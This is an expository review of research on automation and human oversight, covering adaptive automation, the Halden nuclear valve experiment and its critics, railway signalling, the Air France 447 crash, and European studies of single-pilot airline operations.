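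### Adaptive automation: handing tasks back

*Adaptive automation* shifts work between the person and the computer during the task. Ballas (1992) describes a version for pilots who have two tasks. When one becomes harder, the computer takes over the other, and the pilot resumes both once the difficulty returns to normal. The system can also hand work back at set intervals to keep a person informed and in practice. If the person decides when to switch, researchers call the automation *adaptable*.

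There is some evidence that regularly handing tasks back to people reduces the out-of-the-loop problem. In several of the studies that Johnson combined, people who regularly got tasks back detected critical changes more reliably than people who worked with a high degree of automation throughout. The 95% confidence interval for the overall safety benefit, which covers awareness and recovery from failures, runs from 0.05 to 0.55 standard deviations, so the true effect could be negligible or substantial. In one experiment by Kaber and Endsley, periods of adaptive automation helped people monitor a display as a second task, while performance on the main task depended mostly on the level of automation.

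Johnson found that switching produced the largest and most consistent gains when the person's state, such as a high workload, triggered it, and the smallest when poor performance did. In some experiments, performance-based switching increased workload, fatigue and anxiety compared with switching after particular events or letting people choose. A person who has just made a mistake may think they can correct it and resent losing the task. Frequent switching without an obvious reason can also reduce trust, and people may fail to act because they expect the system to.

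Handing work back also takes time. Suppose a controller needs 20 seconds to resolve a conflict by hand, and the system hands back one conflict in ten. That adds an average of two seconds per conflict, slightly less than the 2.4 seconds that the lower degree of automation saved. Handing work back would therefore save a little time overall if so little practice removed the whole 12-second delay, but nobody has shown that it does. Even then, it would lose time overall if the automation failed less often than about one time in six.

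Griffiths and colleagues' results also make it harder to decide how much work to automate. If high workload makes people miss failures, the system should take work away from a busy controller. But if a higher degree of automation slows recovery, the controller will respond more slowly when the system fails. Giving work back raises workload, which could lead to more missed failures. One solution is to hand conflicts back during quiet periods and let the system take over less critical tasks, such as accepting aircraft, when traffic is heavy.

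The system also has to measure the controller's state. Asking for ratings every three minutes is possible in an experiment but may be impractical at work. Recording eye movements and heart rate doesn't interrupt the controller, but Griffiths and colleagues note doubts about how reliably such measures reflect what a person is thinking or feeling.

The benefits for skill are even less certain. One of the two studies in Johnson's analysis that tested manual performance afterwards found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation. The other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation, perhaps because the machine had done the most important parts.

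### Why people take over slowly

Besides loss of awareness, Kaber and Endsley list failures of vigilance, too much trust in the computer and the decay of manual skill as possible reasons for a slow takeover. A designer needs to know which of these matters most, because an alarm that may help an inattentive controller won't teach an unpractised one how to resolve a conflict.

*Inattention* has fairly good support. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people detected over 70% of faults when they monitored a system by hand. Detection fell substantially when automation did the monitoring and people had two other tasks, but not when watching the automation was their only task. People evidently could detect the faults, but the other tasks took their attention.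 In another study, professional controllers were poor at detecting conflicts in recorded traffic that they only watched. They knew the job and had no automation to trust, so passive watching may be enough to cause the problem.

Attention can go to unrelated thoughts as well as to other tasks. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that people who monitor reliable automation use their spare capacity this way. Estimates of how often people's minds wander range from 24% to 60% of the time. In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, students whose automation resolved conflicts were no quicker at accepting or handing over aircraft, although they had less other work to do. They also tended to feel less engaged (p = 0.05). Both results would fit with mind wandering, but accepting an aircraft took only a key press and a click, so the students had little room to get faster.

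*Trust* explains the results less consistently. Students trusted the automation that resolved conflicts 0.95 standard deviations more than the automation that highlighted them, and they were slower when the resolving automation failed. Yet when a student's own trust rose, that student tended to resolve more of the conflicts the automation missed. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that this trust may have come from learning to predict what the automation would do. A controller who has learned which conflicts the automation tends to miss can reasonably trust it with the others. Trust probably does harm mainly when it leads people to stop checking things that the automation gets wrong.

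The students in these experiments had learned the task that day, so *lack of practice* can't mean that their skills had faded over years. But the two groups got different amounts of practice. Over ninety minutes, students with the lower degree of automation had up to thirty conflicts to resolve by hand, while the others had only the six that the automation missed. This could explain part of the 12-second difference. If so, the gap should have grown from the first missed conflict to the last, which the published averages do not show.

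An experimenter could separate noticing a failure from dealing with it by adding an alarm that sounds for every missed conflict. If the 12-second gap then disappeared, the students had been slow to notice; otherwise, they had been slow to understand the situation or to act. Kaber and Endsley's experiment came close to this test because the system handed the task back for a minute, so students did not have to discover a hidden error. Recovery was still slower at some levels of automation than at others, which suggests that noticing is not the only problem. A controller who hears the alarm may still need to find out where the aircraft are going before deciding which one should climb.

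## Nuclear control rooms: does the trade-off hold for professional crews?

The students who took over from failing automation had learned air traffic control that same day. Professional operators know their plant and work in crews, so they may cope better when automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire control room. More automation did not make the crews significantly slower or worse at dealing with a stuck valve, and their situation awareness scores rose. The result started a long argument about whether the experiment could have detected the harm it was designed to test for.

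### Eight crews and a stuck valve

The data came from a 2002 experiment with eight crews of three at the Halden laboratory in Norway. The experiment was not designed to test the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves routine work but makes failures harder to handle. In a typical crew of three, one operator controls the reactor, another controls the turbine, and a shift supervisor directs them. The work was therefore already specialised, and the experiment did not vary that.

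The study varied the degree of automation in a computerised procedure system, software that guides a crew through its operating instructions. The simplest systems only display the next step. Others also check whether the plant is ready for that step, or even carry it out. Every crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation.

Each run had three phases. In the first, which lasted about half an hour, the crew tested the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves and checking that the corresponding relief valves closed again. One relief valve stuck open, so the software could not go on to the next step, and the operators had to close a second valve, the block valve, to stop the flow. In the second phase, the relief system opened its valves again during a disturbance, such as a leak or a failed cooling pump. The crew had to close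 the block valve quickly, before the plant lost coolant and its temperature fell too fast. In the third, the reactor shut down automatically, and the faulty valve caused the same problem again. The faulty valve and the disturbance differed from run to run.

If automation puts people out of the loop, a crew that let the software run the test should know less about the stuck valve and be slower to isolate it later. The researchers timed the crews' responses, scored their performance and asked about their workload. To measure awareness, they asked operators after each run to rate the importance of eight process parameters, then compared their ratings with those of plant experts. Operators also rated how well they had worked with the automation and how far out of the loop they had felt.

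| Measure | Prediction for more automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Slower | No significant effect |
| Task performance after the failure | Worse | No significant effect |
| Workload | Lower | No significant effect |
| Awareness score | Lower | Higher (p = 0.01 for the trend) |
| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop problems | More problems | More problems (p < 0.01) |

Jamieson and Skraaning report in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* that the upward trend accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness scores. A simple comparison of the four conditions gave a weaker result (p = 0.05). When they added data from two more scenarios in the same series, they again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70).

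### From students to licensed operators

Jamieson and Skraaning think the theory itself is at fault. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they argue that laboratory tasks, which students can learn in a few hours, are too simple to predict what happens in a plant, where many automatic devices affect one another. Even the degree of automation can be hard to establish. When they tried to rank six realistic nuclear scenarios by how often and for how long automatic devices had acted, they found that they could justify almost any ranking by choosing a different formula.

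Only four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used people other than students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. The four show little of the predicted pattern, but the meta-analysis counted only significant differences, which small studies rarely produce. One of the four had six participants and another had three per condition. Endsley points out that both found a tendency towards worse performance with more automation. The evidence from professionals is therefore limited, but it doesn't clearly contradict the evidence from students.

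Two other Halden studies leave the same gap. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on awareness or on how people handled failures. Judging by the test statistics, it had only six participants, most of them engineers who worked alone. In the other, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers found 17 cases in which operators were probably out of the loop and 127 in which they seemed to be in it. After experts examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. However, the experiment did not vary the degree of automation, so it does not show how the same crews would have performed with less.

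### What counts as an automation failure

Finally, Skraaning and Jamieson argue that real failures are rarely single, clean events. In a typical experiment, the automation stops or misses something for no reason that participants could discover. They argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023) that both narrow and broad definitions of failure cause problems. If only machine breakdowns count, experiments miss much of what happens in accidents. But two researchers who both study "automation failure" may be studying unrelated things if the term covers everything unexpected.

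Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, lists three kinds of failure on the machine's side, which the warehouse robot can illustrate:

- **Elementary failures** occur in the automation itself, for example when the robot loses power.
- **Systemic failures** occur when automation works as designed but receives bad information, conceals a fault elsewhere or operates outside its limits. A robot that correctly reads a wrong label will fetch the wrong mug.
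- **Interaction breakdowns** come from a design that doesn't suit its users. The robot might switch to another way of choosing orders without telling the packer.

Skraaning lists some other problems separately, including poor training and operators' misunderstandings of the automation.

The kind of failure determines what a person must notice. A robot without power stands still, but one that follows a wrong label keeps delivering baskets, and the packer may see no reason to intervene. In a nuclear plant, an automatic controller might compensate for a leak so well that the readings stay normal until it can no longer keep up. Researchers who applied this list to experiments on automated driving found that only two used systemic failures.

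### Was it a fair test?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections to the valve experiment in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for "degree of automation"). Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on the meta-analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning rejected all five objections in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). Endsley later supported four of the objections and added others, and Jamieson and Skraaning published another reply.

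*The automation never failed.* The fault was in a valve, whereas Wickens and colleagues wanted a test in which the procedure software stopped working or suggested a wrong step. They point out that working software may well help a crew deal with a broken valve. Endsley did not support this objection, because automation in practice often runs into faults elsewhere. Endsley seems right. The software could not finish the procedure, so people had to take over, and a crew that hadn't followed the test would have been at a disadvantage. But the result applies only when software visibly stops, which excludes software that misleads its users. Jamieson and Skraaning have also classified the result inconsistently. A table in their earlier paper lists it under routine performance, while the 2020 article treats it as performance after a failure.

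The objection that the experiment did not measure routine performance is valid. A trade-off requires a gain as well as a loss, and without that measure the experiment could not show whether automation had improved the crews' ordinary work.

*The awareness test measured what operators considered important, not what they knew about the plant's current state.* An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley adds that ratings made after a run may reflect what operators worked out too late to use. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the faulty valve came up throughout the run, so operators didn't have to recall an isolated event. They also note that the meta-analysis accepted indirect measures of awareness. Their complaint about double standards is fair, but ratings of importance still don't measure current knowledge. The test statistics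 also imply that the analysis treated 22 operators as separate cases, although members of a crew had experienced the same events. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that automation kept people better informed.

*Eight crews were too few.* Suppose automation slowed professionals as much as it slowed Griffiths and colleagues' students, by 0.46 standard deviations. If a crew's scores in two conditions correlate at 0.5, eight crews would give about a 20% chance of detecting that effect. An 80% chance would require about 40 crews. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that their analysis with the added scenarios had a statistical power of 94%. That makes a large effect unlikely, but power depends on the size of the effect, and a smaller effect could still matter when a valve is open.

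*The researchers gave too little weight to operators' opinions.* Operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems and poorer cooperation with the software as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that some operators were unfamiliar with the software or disliked it. These self-ratings are weak evidence of what operators knew, but they contradict the claim that the experiment found no support for the lumberjack effect.

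Endsley's main additional point was that a stuck valve would hardly surprise a crew after the first run. The researchers randomised the order of the conditions and report that even in later runs some crews closed the block valve late or never thought of it. Randomisation keeps the order from systematically favouring one condition, but crews would still be less surprised by the fourth stuck valve than by the first. Large differences between crews also make a modest effect harder to detect. Endsley also suggested, wrongly, that the crews had no competing tasks. They were dealing with several developing problems at once.

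The two sides also disagree about how to interpret the theory. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a general prediction, so they don't accept special circumstances as an excuse when an effect fails to appear. Endsley takes it to mean only that more automation makes out-of-the-loop problems more likely. A study of eight crews can't refute that claim, but the claim is also of little use to a designer unless someone works out how much more likely the problems become in a particular control room.

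### Signallers and a closed platform

Railway signalling offers another test with professionals. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson had six signallers, each with at least five years' experience at a large London signal box, run simulated traffic on the lines they controlled every day. They worked alone, so the comparison is about the machine's autonomy, not how a team divides its work.

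At the lowest level of automation, signallers set the route for every train. At the middle level, they could set up fixed routes that the system gave to each arriving train, and had to step in only when a train needed a different route. At the highest level, Automatic Route Setting used the timetable to choose routes and decided which train went first when two conflicted. All three levels are in everyday use on British railways.

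Each run lasted half an hour. After 15 minutes, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed, and the signaller had to send trains around it. Signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes, and the simulator scored how well the trains kept to the timetable.

| Average | High automation | Medium automation | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure | 1.77 | 3.31 | 4.40 |
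| Workload after the closure | 3.69 | 4.37 | 5.52 |
| Timetable score (%) | 84.8 | 81.8 | 75.2 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 1.9 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Workload was lowest with high automation, even during the disruption, because the system kept routing trains in the rest of the area. But workload also rose most at this level, by almost two points compared with about one at the other levels. Balfe and colleagues suggest that this was because the signallers suddenly had to get involved and rebuild their awareness of the traffic. Before the closure, many had been leaning back and watching. With high automation, they spent an average of about six minutes of each 15-minute period doing this, compared with about 20 seconds when they set every route themselves.

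Scores varied least from one signaller to another under high automation. But each score covers the whole half hour, so we can't tell whether performance was also more consistent during the disruption. The difference in average score between high and medium automation was not significant, and two of the six signallers did better with medium. A simpler system with fixed routes may therefore provide much of the benefit.

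The signallers could also restrain the automation by placing an electronic reminder on a piece of track, which stopped the system from sending trains there. They used reminders far more with high automation than at the other levels. In the terms of *Coactive Design*, the reminders made the system directable. A signaller could keep trains away from the closed platform without understanding every decision the system might make.

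This is good evidence that automation can help professionals when conditions change, though it comes from only six people. It is much weaker evidence about the out-of-the-loop problem. The signallers were told about the closure, so they didn't have to discover it, and the researchers did not measure situation awareness because they had no validated test for signalling. An unannounced error by the route-setting system could have produced a different result.

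Automation does not always reduce workload. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) compared nuclear procedure software that acts only with the operator's consent with software that acts unless the operator objects. The second kind sped up responses in some tasks but increased workload in some scenarios, especially for simpler tasks. Operators may feel more hurried when they have to object in time than when they can decide when to agree.

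### What training, crews and displays can contribute

Halden researchers have also tested procedure software that gives wrong information, which the valve experiment did not cover. *Experiments performed in Halden simulators, the link between technology and crew roles* (Bye, 2020) describes a study in which the software sometimes misjudged whether the plant met the conditions for a step. Unlicensed operators noticed when it displayed a red cross even though all the conditions were met, but not when it displayed a green tick even though one was not. A red cross stops the work and makes people look for the reason, while a green tick encourages them to carry on.

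In a follow-up at a power plant's training simulator, a crew avoided this mistake because its members checked everything, as their plant's rules required and as they had trained to do. The two groups differed in more than training, so the comparison can't prove that the rule made the difference. But it suggests that procedures may help professionals escape the lumberjack effect by keeping them in the loop even when the software doesn't require their involvement. This checking takes time and attention. Bye cites research in which confirming steps in computerised procedures increased the shift supervisor's workload.

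*Teamwork* seems to matter most when the procedures don't fit the situation. In a complex accident scenario, crews rated higher for thinking as a team reached a diagnosis sooner (a correlation of −0.60 between rating and time). In a standard version, rating and time were unrelated (0.01). Crews that are good at diagnosis may earn higher ratings for that reason alone, but the contrast fits the idea that people need each other's knowledge more when they have no written instructions to follow.

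Adding someone to the crew is not enough to keep it informed. Some control rooms have a shift technical advisor, whose job is to take an independent view of the situation. In one Halden study, the advisor's presence did not improve the crew's general performance, probably because the supervisor gave the advisor tasks and the advisor became another busy team member. Advisors appeared to have a better overview when they watched the crew on video from another room. An extra person may therefore help awareness mainly if they specialise in following the whole situation and the others leave them free to do it. This arrangement costs an extra salary, and the evidence for it so far comes from observation rather than a controlled comparison.

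Displays can reduce the need to check everything. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human-factors specialists should concentrate on how well a display conveys what automation is doing, both when it fails and when it works as designed but still leads to danger. The procedure software, for example, could show the measured and required pressures beside each green tick, so that an operator could see a mismatch at a glance. But if a faulty sensor had supplied the measured pressure, the display would look normal, and the crew would need a second, independent reading.

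### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A fair test would give licensed crews the same work with different degrees of automation and measure both routine performance and recovery. The automation would first have to work properly for a long period, because people who expect a fault every half hour are unlikely to stop watching. Some crews would then face software that visibly stops, others a false green tick, and others a plant fault that the automation conceals. Researchers would ask about current valve positions and pressures before the crew had discovered the problem, to find out what people knew when they needed it.

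A crew's first failure can surprise it only once, so comparing two degrees of automation would require different crews in each condition. If the effect were the size found in students, the study would need about 150 crews for an 80% chance of detecting it, and more for each further kind of failure. The researchers should also decide beforehand how long a delay is acceptable. If the limit were 30 seconds and the results ruled out a longer delay, they could conclude that automation had not slowed crews by an important amount, rather than only that they had failed to find a difference.

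Halden's newer experiments partly address this. Skraaning describes simulator studies of systemic failures in which automation works toward its goals without detecting a fault, or two automatic systems work against each other. But the studies are small and the operators worked alone, so they don't test whether a colleague would notice what one operator missed.

No single laboratory is likely to recruit 150 licensed crews. Training centres could do it together over several years, since operators already practise in simulators. Watkins and colleagues mention that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects data from such training in a database. The centres would have to agree on a few common scenarios and assign the degree of automation at random. Otherwise, differences between crews with more and less automation could be due to differences between their plants.

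## Airline cockpits: two pilots, an autopilot and proposals for one pilot

Like nuclear operators, airline pilots are licensed and practise in simulators. But usually only two are at the controls, and they can't stop an aircraft in flight while they work out what is wrong. Airlines therefore have detailed rules for keeping both pilots informed while the autopilot does most of the flying. Some manufacturers want to let one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. Researchers working for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded in 2025 that nobody can yet demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots on duty.

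### Who does what during a climb

The *pilot flying* controls the aircraft's path, by hand or by instructing the autopilot. The *pilot monitoring* usually talks to air traffic control, reads checklists, and watches the instruments and the other pilot. The pilots are only mildly specialised, because both know both jobs and they commonly swap between flights. The autopilot's autonomy depends on how much of the flying they leave to it.

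Suppose an aircraft is cruising at 35,000 feet with the autopilot on, and a controller clears it to climb to 37,000. The exact words vary between airlines, but the pilots typically do the following:

| Step | What the pilots do and say | Error this can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | The pilot monitoring repeats the new altitude to the controller while the pilot flying listens | Someone misheard the number |
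| Setting | The pilot flying dials in 37,000 and announces it. The pilot monitoring compares the display with the clearance and says "checked" | The pilot flying dialled the wrong number |
| Mode | The pilot flying starts the climb and reads the autopilot's new mode aloud from the display. The pilot monitoring checks it | The pilot flying pressed the wrong button, or the autopilot did not respond |
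| Approach | The pilot monitoring calls "one thousand to go" at 36,000 feet | Both pilots were thinking about something else |
| Levelling off | The autopilot changes mode by itself. The pilot flying announces the change and the pilot monitoring checks it | The aircraft is about to climb too high |

The pilots read the mode from the display because the button shows only what someone asked for, not what the autopilot is doing. In the terms used for the drone crews, a pilot making a callout pushes information to a partner before the partner has to ask. Callouts take perhaps twenty seconds in a climb that lasts several minutes, so staying aware this way takes very little working time, though it requires a second pilot. Callouts can also become a habit, and a pilot can say "checked" without looking, much as Bainbridge's operators could write down numbers without taking them in.

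Callouts cover single events. When a pilot has been away from the controls, the crew holds a briefing on the state of the aircraft, the weather ahead and any unfinished tasks.

### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, which used the flight data and voice recorders recovered from the sea floor.

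The crew included a third pilot so that each could rest. The captain left the cockpit about eight minutes before the emergency. He had implicitly chosen the co-pilot at the controls as his deputy, although the other co-pilot had more than twice as many flying hours (6,547 against 2,936). The co-pilot at the controls briefed his colleague about turbulence, the temperature and a failed data connection while the captain listened. The captain left no instructions for crossing the storm zone ahead.

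Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the measurements disagreed, and the autopilot and automatic engine control disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a *stall*, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The two co-pilots therefore had to fly by hand, at night and in turbulence, at an altitude where they had never trained to do so. The warning screen listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic engine control, but did not show that the airspeed measurements disagreed, even though the computers had detected this.

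The pilot flying announced that he had the controls and raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. He never said what he was trying to achieve. The pilot monitoring could not easily tell what he was doing, because one pilot's side-stick movements on an Airbus are hard for the other to see. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot monitoring said that they had lost the speeds. The pilot flying had noticed this too, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

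While the pilot monitoring read out warning messages, the aircraft climbed rapidly. He noticed the climb and told the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying agreed and lowered the nose, but not enough. The BEA thinks the pilot monitoring probably took this response as a sign that the problem was under control, and went back to looking for the fault.

Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began and sounded for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. The pilot flying applied full power and kept raising the nose, while the pilot monitoring repeatedly called the captain. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. The pilot monitoring briefly took over the controls, but the pilot flying took them back almost immediately without saying so.

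The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection. The co-pilots told him they had lost control but could not explain how. By then the measured airspeed was so low that the computers treated the data for the stall warning as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was correct, the data became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, although icing had made the airspeed displays wrong for about a minute at most.

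Both co-pilots knew about the loss of airspeed, but they had no shared plan. They also missed a mode change when the guidance bars on their displays, which show a pilot where to steer, disappeared and came back in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Neither pilot called out the new mode. The pilot flying may have followed the bars because he believed they would keep him at cruising altitude.

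### What the investigators concluded and what others added

The recordings show what the pilots said and how they moved the controls, but not why the pilot flying kept raising the nose. BEA offers several hypotheses, including that he feared flying too fast, that he trusted the guidance bars, and that he still wanted to climb above the clouds.

Its list of contributing factors covers more than the crew. It includes the lack of training in manual flying at high altitude, the effect of surprise on how the pilots shared their tasks, the missing message about airspeed, a stall warning without a clear visual signal, and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents. In the incidents BEA studied, crews who lost their airspeed displays in cruise had never carried out the emergency manoeuvre, and many had doubted the stall warning. Other pilots might therefore have made some of the same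 mistakes.

Later accounts often put more weight on the pilots. *The Final Chapter*, an article in Flying magazine, attributes almost all of the events to crew training and expectations. That explanation fits much of BEA's list but gives too little attention to the displays and to what manufacturers and regulators already knew.

The crash only partly fits the out-of-the-loop problem. The pilots did have to take over suddenly when they were out of practice, as Bainbridge would have predicted. But they recognised the loss of airspeed within seconds, and then struggled to connect it with a procedure and coordinate their response. A single accident also can't show whether the same crew would have done better with less automation.

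### How well pilots watch the automation

In *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) tracked the eyes of both pilots in 17 Boeing 737 crews in a simulator, because earlier research had mostly covered only the pilot flying. With the autopilot on, the pilot flying looked less at the instrument that shows pitch and bank, and more at the navigation display. The pilot monitoring also shifted attention that way, rather than compensating. When both pilots watch the same instruments, they can miss the same problem, so the second pilot isn't automatically an independent check.

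In a 2007 experiment by Sarter and colleagues, twenty experienced pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator for an hour while the autopilot did things that were hard to follow. The pilots watched basic values such as speed and altitude much more than the indications of what the automation was doing, and they often missed mode changes they had not commanded. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites the experiment as evidence that a pilot can look at an indication without being aware of it or understanding it. A pilot can also know a value without looking at it, for instance when a colleague calls it out. Researchers therefore need other measures besides eye tracking, such as questions or control movements, to find out what a pilot knew.

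Normal crew behavior is hard to observe on real flights. According to the BEA, French inspectors checked about 80 of Air France's 350,000 flights a year. Crews knew what the inspectors expected and generally behaved accordingly, so good callouts on those flights reveal little about callouts on routine flights without an inspector.

### Letting one pilot sleep

European rules require two pilots on airliners with more than nine passenger seats and on all jet airliners. One pilot may already nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover and a briefing. On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that crew members can take longer breaks.

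*Extended minimum-crew operations* would go further by having one pilot fly alone for up to two and a half hours during the cruise, while the other left the controls and slept for much of that time. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. *Single-pilot operations* would have only one pilot for the entire flight, perhaps with help from the ground.

When only one pilot is awake, that pilot can no longer specialise and has to fly, navigate, talk to controllers and check their own work. Supporters expect more automation to make up for the absent colleague, so the proposal changes both the division of tasks and the machine's autonomy.

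The efficiency case for leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise is that long-haul flights could use smaller crews. If two pilots could fly a route that now needs three, the airline would need a third fewer pilot hours for it. Manufacturers argue that existing automation makes long periods of cruise manageable for one person, and that they can add systems to reduce workload and detect a pilot who falls ill. The off-duty pilot would also have more time to sleep than a short nap allows.

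However, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, did not expect savings under the existing limits on pilots' working hours. They found no sign that regulators planned to relax those limits. Unless regulators do so, an airline would pay for new equipment, procedures and training but might still need the third pilot. The largest gain therefore depends on changing both the rules on working hours and the rule on who must be at the controls.

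### The European safety research

EASA's test was whether flying with one pilot at the controls would offer an *equivalent level of safety* to flying with two. No financial saving can make up for failing that test.

Dutch and German aerospace researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed people in the industry, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They then compared what two pilots could do with what one could do alone until the other was ready to help, in situations ranging from routine radio calls to an engine failure.

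For one experiment, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, had nine crews fly an Airbus A350 simulator. The captain left the cockpit, supposedly to sleep, and the second pilot flew alone. In one scenario, a passenger became increasingly ill. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed, the second just as the captain sat down again. After being called back, captains were supposed to only watch and be briefed until 15 minutes after waking. The pilots flying gave these typical ratings:

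| Rating by the pilot flying | Alone on duty | Both on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand, ill passenger (0 to 10) | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Mental demand, hydraulic failures (0 to 10) | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| Own awareness, ill passenger (maximum 70) | 39.0 | 44.7 |
| Own awareness, hydraulic failures (maximum 70) | 32.8 | 37.4 |

Flying alone was not very demanding for most pilots until a complex failure occurred. Individual ratings varied widely, and nobody flew the same emergencies with both pilots on duty from the start, so the figures don't show how much the captain's absence added to the workload.

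The awareness scores come from SART, a self-rating questionnaire. Captains who had just returned typically rated their awareness at 49.6 and 46.9 in the two scenarios, higher than the pilots who had been there throughout rated theirs. The captains probably did not know more, since SART scores tend to reflect confidence.

One pilot flying alone headed for Lisbon to get help for a passenger, without noticing that strong crosswinds had closed the airport. The crew found the mistake when both pilots reviewed the decision together. In another crew, the returning captain was the first to choose Lisbon. Two pilots can therefore make this mistake too, but the joint review gave them a chance to correct it.

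Captains also began to enter data or join in decisions before the 15 minutes were over in five of the nine flights with the ill passenger and six of the nine with hydraulic failures. This suggests that captains would break a fixed waiting rule in a real emergency. The captains in the experiment had not slept, so it could not test how well a drowsy captain would perform.

### Sleepiness, illness and missing cross-checks

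The literature the researchers reviewed indicates that *sleep inertia*, the impaired thinking that follows waking, can last up to 35 minutes. People also judge their own recovery poorly. In the project's other experiment, which used an Airbus A320 simulator, crews handled an engine fire about as well after an interrupted rest as otherwise. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, and few crews took part. Participants still said it was difficult to resume working as a crew. To help with this, Rutten and colleagues recommend systems that summarise what happened during the rest, and text messages from controllers that the returning pilot can read.

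While one pilot rests, the other may struggle to stay awake. In the same experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot flying, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Fatigue is already common with two pilots. Walsh (2026), in *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*, reports that nearly 77% of respondents had experienced "microsleeps" in the cockpit in the previous four weeks. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, commissioned the analysis. According to EconoTimes' *European Pilot Survey Finds Fatigue Often Goes Unreported* (2026), the survey was a voluntary online poll with 7,198 responses to its central questions. Tired pilots may have been more likely to answer.

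A second pilot considerably reduces the danger of having no one awake at the controls. If each pilot were asleep 1% of the time, independently of the other, both would be asleep only 0.01% of the time, compared with 1% for one pilot alone at the controls. The real benefit is smaller because two pilots on the same night flight tend to get tired together.

A second pilot can also notice when the other falls ill. In a 1971 simulation cited by Rutten and colleagues, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes, averaging 90 seconds, to detect that a partner was subtly incapacitated. If a flight attendant instead checked on a lone pilot every 15 minutes, a collapse at a random moment would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average. The attendant might also miss subtle signs, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew. Sensors can track eyelids or heart rate, but Rutten and colleagues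 found no instrument that detects every kind of impairment as well as another pilot does.

The third main concern was the loss of the second pilot's cross-check. A computer can check predictable tasks, such as whether the altitude setting matches a clearance sent as text. Judging whether a particular airport is a sensible place to land is much harder to automate. The researchers found no technical or procedural replacement for the second pilot's check, and a person who checks their own decision may repeat the original mistake. Another practical problem, which no display can solve, was that the lone pilot might urgently need the toilet before the other had recovered from sleep.

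Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They could not assess how well several planned systems would work because manufacturers had not given them the details, so their conclusion doesn't prove that the proposal would cause more accidents. But the burden of proof lies with those who want to remove a safeguard. Cross-checking failed to save Air France 447, but it was the pilot monitoring who noticed the climb, so the accident doesn't weaken the case for keeping that safeguard.

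### Where manufacturers, unions and regulators stand

Aircraft manufacturers asked EASA to consider both concepts, and in *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025), AFM expected Airbus to continue its research. Pilots' unions oppose them. FLYER reported that the European Cockpit Association took the research as a sign that the idea had stalled for now. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) has joined a campaign for at least two pilots at every stage of every flight, and in *Safety Starts With 2* it calls reduced crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation". The manufacturers' interest in selling products and the unions' interest in protecting jobs don't settle whether a lone pilot can detect and correct their own errors.

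After its research, EASA held that it needed more studies and new technology before it could recommend single-pilot flights on large airliners (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research*, 2025). The two-pilot rule was still in place in late 2026. By then EASA was also moving towards specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). These could eventually apply to software that checks a lone pilot's decisions, but they would not by themselves allow an airline to remove a pilot from the cockpit.

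The US Federal Aviation Administration ended a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. The decision affected about 1,250 aircraft, according to Comoglio (2026) in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*. The jets are much smaller than airliners, so the decision does not directly concern the European proposals.

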